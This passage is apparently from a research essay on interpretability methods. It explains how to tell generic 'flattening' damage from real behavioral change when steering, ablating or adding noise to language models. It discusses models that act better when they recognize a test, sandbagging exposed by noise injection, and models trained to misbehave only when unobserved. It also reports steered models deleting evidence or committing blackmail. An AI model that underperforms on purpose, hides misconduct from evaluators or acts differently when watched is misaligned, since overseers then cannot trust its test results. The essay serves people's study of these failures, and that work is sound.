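Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a behavioral effect because the altered model scored lower on a capability check. A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability. When Vu and Nguyen steered models by rotating their activations, scores on a small version of GSM8K fluctuated partly because of answer formatting, even though the models often reached the right result.

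A loss can also follow from the intended effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward lower or higher confidence on questions it could skip. From the lowest confidence setting to the highest, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. The number of right answers per 100 questions still rose from about 20 to about 50. If the model did as well as before on the questions it was already answering, it got about half of the additional ones right. We'd expect this drop in accuracy from a more confident model attempting harder questions.

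A rise in perplexity can be an intended effect of steering. Braun and colleagues point out that a model steered away from toxic language should become worse at predicting toxic text. Researchers can avoid counting this effect as damage by measuring perplexity on text unrelated to the behavior.

An intervention can also damage a model's capabilities and still have a specific effect. For example, steering might lower math accuracy by 10 points and separately make a model less sycophantic. At Raj's 1-point budget, most settings exceeded the accuracy-loss limit on new questions, but nearly all kept their behavioral effect. Random directions with a similar off-target KL had almost no effect on the behavior on average. So damage alone is a poor explanation for those effects, even where the model did lose capability.

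Reversing an intervention can help show whether its side effects depend on its content. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction erased these gains or turned them into losses. General damage would tend to lower scores in both directions. The researchers conclude that the side effects came from overlap between concepts inside the model, so even a drop in a capability score can be a specific effect of the chosen direction.

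## Which measurements tell flattening from a real change of behavior?

Researchers can tell flattening from a real change of behavior by using questions whose original answers fall on both sides of the neutral point and pushing the model in both directions. Flattening moves answers toward the neutral point from either side, and it tends to do so whichever way the intervention pushes. If the content of the intervention changes the behavior, answers should mostly move in one direction, and reversing the intervention should reverse the movement. Every such test can miss something, so a single result is rarely enough.

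### Plot each change against its starting point

The first test requires only the scores for a set of items before and after the intervention. Each item is a point on a plot, with its starting score on the horizontal axis and its change in score on the vertical axis.

Under the mixture formula, an item that starts at *p* changes by λ(*u* − *p*), so a plot of change against *p* is a line with slope −λ that crosses zero at the neutral point *u*. A constant push moves every item by the same amount, so the line is horizontal.

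*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) reports an experiment that steered a model toward pragmatic interpretations, such as reading "some" as "some but not all". Applying the same steering to every item increased pragmatic interpretation by similarly large amounts for most items, regardless of how the model had tended to interpret them before. Flattening could also raise every item if they all started below the neutral point, but it couldn't raise them past it.

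*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a research update about the open model Qwen3.6-27B, presents a harder case. Its steering vector was made from pairs of prompts, one saying that a script would check the answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. Steering toward automated grading made the model more violent in simulated scenarios and more Machiavellian.

Sridharan, who ran the 14-model study of concept injection, replicated some of this in a comment. The prompt pairs seemed to vary both who did the grading and whether the grader rewarded correctness or overall quality. Sridharan therefore split the vector into an "evaluator-only" part and a "criterion-only" part, and compared them with a random vector of the same length as the original. The table shows how strongly the model expressed six traits, apparently on the original post's scale, where another language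 model rates replies from 0 to 100. The slopes in the last row are calculated from these scores.

| Trait | Unsteered | Original vector | Evaluator only | Criterion only | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 77 | 62 | 68 | 70 | 78 |
| Openness | 84 | 68 | 77 | 80 | 87 |
| Machiavellianism | 34 | 34 | 44 | 27 | 31 |
| Narcissism | 21 | 30 | 37 | 21 | 23 |
| Psychopathy | 5 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
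| Power-seeking | 19 | 33 | 42 | 13 | 24 |
| Slope of change against unsteered score | | −0.32 | −0.34 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

The evaluator-only column looks a lot like flattening. Both high scores fell, all four low scores rose, and the fitted line crosses zero at 61. Replacing about a third of the answers with random ones that average 61 would produce the same line.

Regression to the mean can also produce a downward slope. But every column in the table uses the same unsteered scores, so chance variation in those scores should have made the random vector's line slope downward too. That line is almost level, which suggests that chance contributed little and that steering with a vector of this length doesn't by itself flatten these scores, although Sridharan tried only one random vector.

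The bigger problem is that the desirable traits started high and the undesirable ones started low. A vector that gave the model a worse character would lower agreeableness and openness and raise the other four, just as flattening would, so we can't use the slope to distinguish the two.

Of the four undesirable traits, psychopathy started furthest from the neutral point, so flattening should have raised it the most, by about 19 points. It rose by only 10, while power-seeking rose by 23. Across these four traits, the slope for the evaluator-only vector is about zero. Sridharan also reports that conscientiousness, neuroticism and the trait for resisting shutdown didn't change under any vector, although flattening should have moved any of them that started far from neutral. A change of character therefore seems the better explanation, but four traits are far too few to distinguish a slope of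 zero from a slope of −0.34.

### Add items that start on the unexpected side

A better set of items would include some desirable traits that start low and some undesirable ones that start high. For example, a cautious chatbot might start low on spontaneity and high on long-windedness. The table shows what three explanations predict for the model's agreement with statements about itself.

| Statement | Flattening | Worse character | Push toward agreement |
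|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, starts high ("I keep my promises") | Falls | Falls | Rises, if it has room |
| Undesirable, starts low ("I break promises when it suits me") | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Desirable, starts low ("I am spontaneous") | Rises | Falls or stays the same | Rises |
| Undesirable, starts high ("I am long-winded") | Falls | Rises or stays the same | Rises, if it has room |

Questionnaires often include reverse-worded items, like the two statements about promises. These can reveal a push toward agreement, but they don't distinguish flattening from a worse character, because both predict the same movements in the first two rows and differ only in the last two.

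The new items can also mislead. A desirable trait that starts at 2 out of 100 has almost no room to fall, so a starting score of 20 or 30 is more useful. People may disagree about whether a trait is desirable, and a worse character might affect some traits but not others. Including plain facts can help, because if agreement that Paris is in France falls along with agreement about keeping promises, a change of character is a poor explanation for both.

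Luo and colleagues used mirrored questions to test their vector against sycophancy. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user gave the wrong answer and one in which the user gave the right answer. A vector that makes a model more factual should improve its answers to the first kind of prompt without worsening its answers to the second.

Luo and colleagues tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correcting a wrong user, the result that a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right. They consider this consistent with a general tendency to oppose the user.

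Flattening could produce the same pattern wherever the model initially favored the user's answer, because it would weaken that preference on both prompts, whether the user's answer was right or wrong. Questions on which the model already disagreed with the user would help separate the two explanations, since a tendency to oppose the user would strengthen the disagreement and flattening would weaken it.

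### Reverse the intervention

A researcher can also subtract the steering vector instead of adding it, and divide the effects into two parts:

common part = (effect of adding + effect of subtracting) / 2

directional part = (effect of adding − effect of subtracting) / 2

If the vector only flattens answers, adding and subtracting it should have similar effects, so the part the two effects share will be large. If the vector's content matters, the effects should go in opposite directions, so the part that reverses between adding and subtracting will be large.

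Adding the sycophancy vector from Luo and colleagues changed the logit difference by +4.23, and subtracting it changed it by −3.90. The common part (half the sum of the two effects) is 0.17 and the directional part (half their difference) is 4.07, so flattening explains very little of this result. The separation was less clean when Luo and colleagues made and tested a vector from a new set of factual claims in the same model. The effects were +0.37 and −0.90, which gives a common part of −0.27 and a directional part of 0.63.

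In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) trained some models to choose harmful actions only when nobody was likely to catch them, then looked for a direction that would make these models believe it was safe to misbehave. Adding the direction made the models choose harmful actions more often. But subtracting it had a similar effect, so the researchers concluded that the direction was probably not meaningful.

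The common part varies with the direction, so we can't subtract a fixed amount of damage from every effect. In the sycophancy experiment, isotropic random directions raised the logit difference by 1.12 on average, but the common part for the real vector was only 0.17. The other directions that Luo and colleagues tested help explain this difference. The table pairs groups of directions whose cosines with the real vector were roughly opposite.

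| Cosine with the real vector | Effect of positive group | Effect of negative group | Common part | Directional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About ±0.12 | +2.31 | +1.09 | 1.70 | 0.61 |
| About ±0.49 | +3.60 | −0.70 | 1.45 | 2.15 |
| About ±0.9 | +4.13 | −3.40 | 0.36 | 3.76 |

The common part shrank as the directions became more like the real vector, possibly because all of these directions had the same off-target KL, so a direction that put more of its disturbance into the behavior disturbed everything else less. The figures are rough because the groups mix different kinds of random direction, but subtracting the random average of 1.12 from the real effect of 4.23 would probably remove too much.

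A large directional part doesn't show that the vector's intended content caused the effect, because adding and subtracting a random vector can also have different effects. In Sridharan's replication of *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, the model leaked confidential information in a simulated company 34 percent of the time when Sridharan subtracted the original vector at a strength of 0.3, and 92 percent when Sridharan added it. With the random vector, the rates were 94 percent for subtraction and 48 percent for addition. The directional part was 29 points for the original vector and 23 for the random one, though Sridharan considers this test reliable only at a strength of 0.1. Researchers should therefore reverse the random directions too, and check whether the real vector's directional part is unusually large.

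A real effect can also fail the reversal test. In a reply to another commenter, the post's researchers describe a second vector, made by comparing prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering toward the human grader made the model less harmful in the simulated scenarios, but steering the other way didn't make it more harmful. Perhaps the opposite of "a human will grade this" has no clear meaning for the model. If steering one way lowers harm by 40 points and steering the other way does nothing, the common and directional parts are each 20 points, so half of a real effect will look like flattening.

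Probabilities near 0 or 100 percent can create a false common part as well. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with 95 percent probability, and a vector raises the logit difference by 2 in one direction and lowers it by 2 in the other. The probability of "Yes" will rise to 99 percent in the first case and fall to 72 percent in the second. The common part is zero when calculated from logits, but when calculated from probabilities it is a drop of 9 points, which looks like flattening.

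This test is mainly for steering. Ablation has no exact opposite, though a researcher can double the component of the residual stream along a direction instead of removing it. Noise and quantization have no intended direction to reverse.

### Compare with an unsteered model at a higher temperature

Raising the temperature only flattens a model's answers. A researcher can raise the temperature of the unsteered model until its entropy matches the steered model's, and then compare the two models' answers. If steering only flattened the answers, the two sets should be about the same.

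Suppose a model puts 70 percent of its probability on a rating of 6, 20 percent on 5 and 10 percent on 4. Its average rating is 5.6 and its entropy is 1.16 bits. After steering, it puts 20 percent on 6, 28 percent on 5 and 52 percent on 4, for an average of 4.7 and an entropy of 1.47 bits. Doubling the temperature of the unsteered model also raises its entropy to 1.47 bits, but lowers its average rating only to 5.3. Flattening can therefore account for about 0.3 points of the 0.9-point drop.

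*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning at similar entropy, because the trained model's output was more predictable. On one set of competition math problems, raising the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, about the same as the base model's.

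*Neural FOXP2* (2026) proposes a similar control for an intervention that changes a model's default language. The paper warns that apparent improvements often come from generic effects such as flattening, so it compares the intervention with other disturbances tuned to cause the same change in entropy or the same KL divergence. The intervention lowered entropy by 0.19, making the model more certain, so the matched control had to do the same.

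Some researchers raise the temperature without matching entropy. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) adds a condition with a temperature of 0.9 or 1.0 to check whether steering makes a model more creative or only more variable. This is a useful first check, but if the hotter model is less creative than the steered one, the reason may only be that its output still varies less.

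*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) repeated part of its main experiment, which always took the most likely token, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.8. The overall pattern stayed the same, so the way of choosing tokens is unlikely to have caused the result. This test doesn't show whether steering flattened the probabilities, because the steered and unsteered models ran at the same temperature.

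Sometimes a control can't be matched to the main condition. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), more random sampling raised the entropy of the agents' actions but didn't reproduce the pattern of behavior under study. The researchers had planned to accept a control only if its entropy was within 0.15 of the main condition's on every measure. The closest setting differed by 1.171, so they treated none of the settings as matched.

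When a question has only two answers, a temperature chosen to match the entropy on that same question will always succeed, so the match isn't evidence of flattening. Only two distributions have a given entropy, such as 80/20 and 20/80. If steering lowers a firm "No" from 98 to 80 percent, some temperature will also lower it to 80 percent, whatever caused the drop. The researcher should instead choose the temperature on other questions that start with similar confidence, then apply it to the question of interest. If that temperature lowers the "No" only to 90 percent, the rest of the drop needs another explanation.

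Comparing the steered model with an unsteered model at a higher temperature works best for single-token answers. In a longer answer, the higher temperature occasionally makes the model pick an unlikely word, and the rest of the answer has to follow from it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that the base model performed worse at temperatures above 1 because its text became less coherent. The unsteered model might therefore lose a behavior for reasons that don't apply to the steered one.

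Finally, a vector can make a model less certain because of what the vector represents, as when G. and Lindsey steered toward high surprise. The result would look much like a higher sampling temperature, even though the vector didn't simply damage the model. Researchers can check for this by splitting the change in entropy into common and directional parts. General damage should raise entropy when steering in either direction, while a vector related to confidence should raise it in one direction and lower it in the other.

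### Vary the strength

As the intervention gets stronger, flattening should move an answer toward the neutral point but not past it, while a vector with relevant content can push the answer past it. The two effects can look the same at a single strength.

A full curve includes negative strengths. Flattening moves an answer that starts at "No" toward "Yes" on both sides of zero, so the curve is V-shaped, whereas a directional effect makes the curve rise from one end to the other.

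*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the average logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fits a straight line. The line's slope is the "steerability score", a measure that other researchers introduced. A symmetric V-shaped curve has a slope of zero because its two halves cancel out. Symmetric flattening therefore doesn't change the score, so a vector that strongly flattens answers and one that does nothing could both score zero.

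The same work reports the share of items that move in the wrong direction. This share would be more informative alongside the items' starting points. If most of the items that move the wrong way already favored the target answer, flattening is a likely cause. If their starting points are evenly spread, the vector is probably just unreliable.

A smooth curve is weak evidence that the content of an intervention matters, because stronger disturbances usually flatten answers more. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, intervened at up to eight places in a model at once and measured the effect at ten strengths. For refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, all 48 curves moved steadily toward the target as the strength increased. But none of these interventions passed Zhang's reversal test, which applies the opposite push to prompts that already show the target behavior.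 To pass, the result had to be at least twice as far from the target behavior as from the original behavior.

That failure doesn't prove that the interventions only flattened the answers, because they may have been too weak. Even in the forward direction, none of them got close enough to the target to meet Zhang's standard. A less demanding test would be whether the opposite push moved the answer back at all.

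### Try the tests on known cases

If none of these tests detects a real change, they may be too insensitive. A positive control, an intervention already known to work, helps rule this out. The vector for continuing English text in French is a good example because any reader can see the change of language. It also outperformed all three families of random directions.

A positive control with an obvious effect doesn't show whether a test can detect weaker effects. To check this, Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with known cosines to the direction that raised the sycophancy score fastest. The average effect was 1.70 logits at a cosine of 0.02 and 4.27 at 0.20. They counted a direction as detected if it beat 95 percent of the random directions in each of the three families. Only the directions at 0.20 were reliably detected, and those at 0.15 were not. The real sycophancy vector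 had a cosine of 0.154, so this test could easily have missed a vector like it.

A second positive control should test known flattening, which researchers can produce by dividing the unsteered model's logits by 1.5. They can then run the result through the same analysis. For yes-or-no questions, a plot of each change in the logit difference against its starting value should have a slope of −0.33. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the items or the calculation, and a level line in the main experiment would be weak evidence against flattening.

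### A short protocol

Most of these tests involve choices that researchers could make in ways that produce the result they want. Clymer and colleagues warn that researchers could make a method for catching deceptive models look effective by trying one setting after another, and they generally avoided choosing settings based on accuracy. Luo and colleagues chose intervention strengths without seeing the behavior scores, fixed their test in advance, and kept a record of failed runs.

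An experiment on a fading behavior could follow these steps:

1. Run the unaltered model twice on a large set of items. Use the first run to choose items on both sides of the neutral point and to place them on the horizontal axis. Measure changes from the second run.
2. Choose the layer and strengths on separate prompts. Prepare random directions with the same off-target KL.
3. Test the real vector, and as many of the random directions as possible, at several positive and negative strengths. Record the logits of all valid answers, their total probability and the entropy.
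4. Plot the changes against the starting points, and calculate the common and directional parts for every direction.
5. Choose a temperature on control questions and apply it to the unaltered model on the main items.
6. Run the same analysis on one intervention known to change behavior and one known to flatten answers.

Before step 3, the researchers should write down the neutral point, the final list of items, the measurement scale, the strengths, the number of random directions and how closely the entropies must match. They should also state which result would count as flattening, such as a clear downward slope that crosses zero near the chosen neutral point, together with a common part larger than the directional part. They might attribute a change to the vector only if answers cross the neutral point and the vector's directional part exceeds that of at least 95 percent of the random directions.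 Results that meet neither standard should count as undecided. If both flattening and a directional effect are present, the researchers should report the size of each.

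## If conduct in a safety test changes under intervention, was the model pretending?

A change in conduct under intervention doesn't necessarily mean the model was pretending. If a model behaves perfectly in a safety test and then misbehaves under an intervention, it may have behaved well only because it recognized the test, but the intervention may also have damaged its judgment. The opposite case, where a model does badly on a test of ability and improves under an intervention, is easier to interpret. Damage can't give a model knowledge, so a large enough improvement means the model had more ability than it first showed.

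### Steering Claude away from the idea of a test

Many safety tests tempt a model to do something harmful in an invented situation. In one, a model working for a company has broken the rules and learns that it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Anthropic describes 100 such scenarios in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its public report on the 2025 model. Claude did nothing misaligned, meaning harmful or dishonest, in any of them, but over 80 percent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

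Anthropic then steered Claude away from 14 directions that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were interpretable features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering away from any of the 14 made Claude mention testing less often. For some directions, it also made Claude misbehave in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios, though for most the rate was 1 to 5 percent or zero.

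*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on this research, calls 8 percent a "more realistic" rate and treats the original zero as a way of getting past the audit. The researcher in the invented example about promises makes the same inference, taking the milder answer to be the real one.

A rate of zero can only rise, so any disturbance that changed Claude's actions would have looked like a loss of good conduct. Shrinking the final logits in proportion isn't enough to explain the rise, because Anthropic had the model always write its most likely token, and shrinking doesn't change which token that is. The steering must have changed the most likely token somewhere in the response, but a general disturbance could also have done that where two tokens were almost equally likely.

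### How much the random features rule out

To check for this, Anthropic also steered with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 14 chosen vectors produced any misconduct. If chosen and random vectors were equally likely to cause misconduct, and seven vectors did, the chance that all seven would be chosen ones is about 1 percent. If only three did, the chance is 18 percent. The highest misconduct rate, 8 to 9 percent, is less informative than it looks because it is the highest of 14 attempts.

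The match between the two groups was also imperfect. The four vectors made from prompt pairs had varying lengths, and the random features matched only the other ten. Anthropic chose the steering strengths ad hoc, aiming for large visible effects without much garbled text. It recommends more systematic methods for future experiments.

Results on other tests are mild evidence that steering didn't damage Claude's judgment in general. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Claude's misconduct rose from zero to one or a few cases. In a test about financial crimes, it stayed at zero under every steering vector, whereas general damage might have caused misconduct there too. Claude had mentioned testing in only 10 percent of the financial scenarios before steering, so its good conduct there probably didn't depend much on recognizing a test.

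Anthropic also steered an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved slightly even without steering. Steering raised its misconduct further than the final version's, in some cases above the roughly 11 percent rate of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, when unsteered. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement during training came from recognizing tests and some did not. Some improvement independent of test recognition is plausible, because the final version behaved better under the same kind of steering. But the earlier version's refusals may simply have been easier to overturn.

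### Recognizing a test without pretending

Even if awareness of testing did improve Claude's conduct, that wouldn't prove Claude was pretending. Anthropic points out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Similarly, a person who drives more carefully after passing a police car doesn't necessarily drive recklessly the rest of the time.

The steering may also have removed something besides awareness. In one transcript, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests the vector may have pushed the model into taking every action the scenario offered, or may have degraded its reasoning somewhat. Either would be a kind of regression toward a default, because the scenario leads toward deleting the files and a model that reasons less carefully may just go along with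 it.

The vectors might also mix awareness of testing with ethical behavior, but Anthropic finds this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. It is harder to rule out that steering weakens useful suspicion. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" is probably useful in ordinary work, for example when someone sends the model a forged invoice. Turning that feature down might make the model easier to mislead than it would ever be in real use, in which case the steered rate of misconduct would overestimate the real rate.

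One piece of evidence avoids these problems because it involves no intervention. From 1,000 responses by the earlier version of the model, Anthropic examined those that didn't mention testing. In these, the activity of four test-related features predicted, slightly better than chance, whether the model behaved well. Awareness of being tested therefore probably plays some part in the model's natural behavior, though Anthropic stresses that the relationship is weak. The relationship could also arise because the scenarios that look most like tests are the ones where the misconduct is most blatant.

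### A vector about bookshelves

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026. They tested it in a scenario where it could commit blackmail. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, they used Anthropic's prompt pairs and several unrelated ones. One vector came from the unrelated pair "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf".

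The bookshelf vector reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness of testing. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it never did and often remarked on being in a test. Smith gives no exact rates, so it is hard to know how closely the two effects matched.

Reversing the vector reversed the effect, so this isn't regression toward neutral. But as with Sridharan's random vector, the large directional part of the effect was unrelated to any intended content. A vector made from a single pair of sentences may carry many incidental differences between them, and the team applied its vectors at all layers at once, which could magnify any of these differences. The team checked mathematics and tool use with the MATH and BFCL benchmarks, which wouldn't necessarily reveal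 such a problem.

The result suggests that Anthropic's control was too easy to beat. Random features may have little effect on blackmail or file deletion even if vectors from unrelated prompt pairs have a large effect. Similarly, isotropic directions were easier to beat than shuffled ones in the sycophancy audit. We don't know how a bookshelf vector would have affected Claude.

However, the bookshelf vector also changed how often GLM-5 talked about tests. It may have affected blackmail by changing the model's awareness of testing, if its direction happened to overlap with the one for awareness. In that case the vector would be a bad control, but awareness could still be what restrained the model. Other results fit this explanation less well. Some vectors reduced talk of testing and also reduced misconduct in the responses that didn't mention testing, and applying a vector more strongly sometimes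 reversed its effect. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show a real effect of recognizing tests.

An unrelated vector doesn't need to be neutral to serve as a baseline. Its purpose is to show how large an effect can be when the content is irrelevant, and the bookshelf vector did this very well. Smith recommends that AI companies rely less on such baselines because they aren't neutral, which seems mistaken. It would be better to test dozens of unrelated prompt pairs and check whether the effects of the test-related vectors stand out from theirs.

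### A model with a known difference

We don't know how Claude or GLM-5 would behave if they were certain a situation was real, so there is nothing to check the steered behavior against. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) solves this by training a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. The researchers also taught the model that a particular cue always meant it was being tested.

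They then steered the model toward acting as if it were deployed, using a vector taken from the model before this training. The vector therefore couldn't contain anything the training had taught the model about type hints. It still made the model behave as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present.

This is good evidence that steering can reveal a difference between a model's behavior in tests and in deployment. But misconduct by a steered model is strong evidence of such a difference only if steering rarely causes misconduct in models without one. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a model behaves well only in tests, and that steering would expose such a model 90 percent of the time. If steering also caused similar misconduct in 5 percent of honest models, seeing it would raise our estimate to 82 percent. If it did so in 60 percent of honest models, our estimate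 would rise only to 27 percent. The type-hint experiment is relevant to the 90 percent figure, and the bookshelf vector is a reason to worry about the rate in honest models.

Writing type hints is also a harmless habit that the researchers had recently taught the model. An intervention might have quite a different effect on misconduct that a model avoids for several reasons.

### When awareness and misconduct come apart

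If awareness of testing were all that held a model back, reducing it should reliably increase misconduct. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) tested nine ways of steering Kimi-K2.5, the most test-aware open model in its survey. Of the four from Anthropic's reports, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength.

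So lower awareness doesn't have to bring out worse behavior in Kimi. Steering in either direction reduced harm, perhaps because it disturbed the model. A scheme such as blackmail takes several steps, and a disturbed model may fail to carry it out. Another possibility is that the new vector mainly controls whether the model talks about tests. In a separate model trained to respond to tests, the same researchers found steering could produce test-like behavior without a proportional increase in such talk. A model that has stopped mentioning tests may therefore still recognize them.

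Awareness can even have the opposite effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, edited the weights of three open reasoning models to raise or lower their awareness of testing. The edits changed how often the models mentioned being tested. On one set of prompts, one edit raised the rate in QwQ-32B from 18 percent to 58 percent, and the opposite edit lowered it to below 1 percent.

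Raising the models' awareness of being tested made them carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks were plainly hypothetical, such as an attack on a website with a made-up address. This makes sense if models are less likely to refuse when nobody can be hurt. When the tasks involved real data, the results varied by model, and lowering awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried them out. A researcher who had tested only Qwen3 on tasks involving real data might have concluded that greater awareness of being tested generally makes models behave better.

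It also helps to use a model that sometimes misbehaves without intervention. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* describes a scenario in which Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, commits blackmail about two thirds of the time. Steering along a direction that contrasts desperation with calm could raise or lower that rate, and flattening could explain only one of those changes. This test was impossible with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its rate of misconduct could not fall any further.

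### Later system cards

Anthropic has become more cautious about perfect safety test results. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declines to report full results from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model had often recognized the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in real situations. This position is sensible whether or not the model was pretending.

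Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 extends the steering experiments to tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, steering against one of the vectors moderately increased misconduct and reduced talk of testing. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. The steered model still misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5 did without steering. These comparisons are useful, but they don't show whether vectors from unrelated prompt pairs would have had as large an effect as the one that increased misconduct.

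thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the steered model mainly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic allows that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in real use as well as in tests. If so, the steering would have disabled a safeguard that also works outside tests. thezvi says this shouldn't be very hard to test. Researchers could steer the model on realistic requests that it doesn't take for tests and see whether it still becomes easier to misuse.

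*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. Steering made that model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. If these models had been hiding aims of their own, we might have expected the last three to change most. We'd also expect a model whose judgment has become worse to comply with other people's harmful requests. Neither observation is conclusive, because the steering may not have removed awareness completely. By thezvi's account, steering Opus 4.6 had little effect on awareness that the model didn't mention.

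### Noise that raises a score

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the other case where an intervention might expose a pretense. For instance, a model might hide a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions on its release. Tice, Kreer and colleagues reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) that random noise should almost never improve an honest model's performance much. In a sandbagging model, the noise might disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability.

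In one experiment, researchers instructed models to do badly and added noise to their weights at 100 strengths, then repeated this with new noise. They divided the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models that were underperforming.

Random answers alone can raise accuracy if the model starts below chance. The table applies the mixture formula to four-option questions, where a random answer is right 25 percent of the time.

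| Share of random answers | Starting at 5% | Starting at 25% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Half | 15% | 25% | 37.5% |
| All | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model that starts at 5 percent can triple its score to 15 percent when half its answers become random, and reach 25 percent when they all do, without recovering any hidden knowledge. Only a score above 25 percent exceeds what random answers give on average.

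Taking the best of many attempts further raises the score to expect from chance alone. If 100 noisy copies of a model guessed at random on 100 questions, the best would typically score about 36 percent. A score of 30 percent is therefore weak evidence of recovered knowledge when it is the highest of a hundred.

On the other hand, a score of 5 percent is suspicious even without added noise. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions has less than one chance in eight million of getting five or fewer right. A model that scores this low is almost certainly identifying many of the correct answers and avoiding them, unless there is a technical fault, such as answers in a format that the scoring program can't read. If noise only brings the score back to chance, that therefore doesn't matter much for detecting sandbagging, but it is a serious problem for researchers who want to measure how capable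 the model is.

### Recovery that guessing can't explain

Several of Tice and colleagues' results are higher than random answers would produce. They told Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three quarters of the answers wrong, which would put the models at 25 percent, the same score that random answers would give on average. If Mistral obeyed, its ratio of 2.44 on a set of science questions means it rose from 25 to about 61 percent. Llama's ratio of 1.18 on questions about hazardous knowledge would be a rise to only 29 percent, which the best of many copies answering at random could easily reach.

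The Phi-3 models are harder to judge because they were told to get the vast majority of questions wrong. A ratio of 1.76 could mean that accuracy rose from 10 to 18 percent, which random answers could explain, or from 30 to 53 percent, which is too high for random answers. The highest ratio, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, is harder to explain by random answers, which would produce it on average only if accuracy had started below 2.5 percent. A rise from 7 to 72 percent would give the same ratio. Publishing the accuracies next to the ratios would settle these cases.

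In another test, Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to keep its score at or below a set percentage, which they varied. Noise improved the score by more than 10 percent for every limit below 70 percent. With a limit of 50 or 60 percent, the model would have started well above chance, so random answers would have lowered its score. The improvement is strong evidence that noise can weaken the model's response to the instruction while leaving its knowledge intact.

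Math problems with open-ended answers give similar evidence, since a random number is almost never right. Noise raised the GSM8K scores of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by about 80 percent when the models were told to do badly. It also raised the score of a model trained to show its math ability only when given a password, to about five times the original, though this figure varied a lot between runs.

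In the most realistic case, Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best but also planted a developer's note saying the model would lose its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5 percent. The model solved two thirds of 30 problems, and in at least one failure it reasoned that it should give a wrong answer to protect its deployment. Two noisy copies solved all 30. Luck is a very poor explanation, since a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts.

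The successful copies didn't mention the note in their reasoning. Noise may have made them overlook it rather than made them more honest about their abilities. This doesn't matter for a test of ability, because the right answers show the ability either way. The evidence that the original model underperformed on purpose comes mainly from its written reasoning, not from the effect of noise. The underperformance was also fragile. Removing a phrase about monitoring from the instructions restored full performance without any noise.

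A failure to improve under noise is much less informative. The noise may damage an ability before it disrupts the sandbagging, particularly on hard tasks where one mistake ruins the answer. Tice and colleagues raise this concern and note that they have only one case of a model underperforming without being instructed or specially trained to.

### Which answers did the model hold back?

An independent researcher combined both kinds of intervention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found a direction that distinguished prompts about testing from prompts about real use, told the model to underperform, and steered it along that direction. At the layer chosen in advance, steering across the full range changed accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, which didn't stand out from the effects of 24 random directions.

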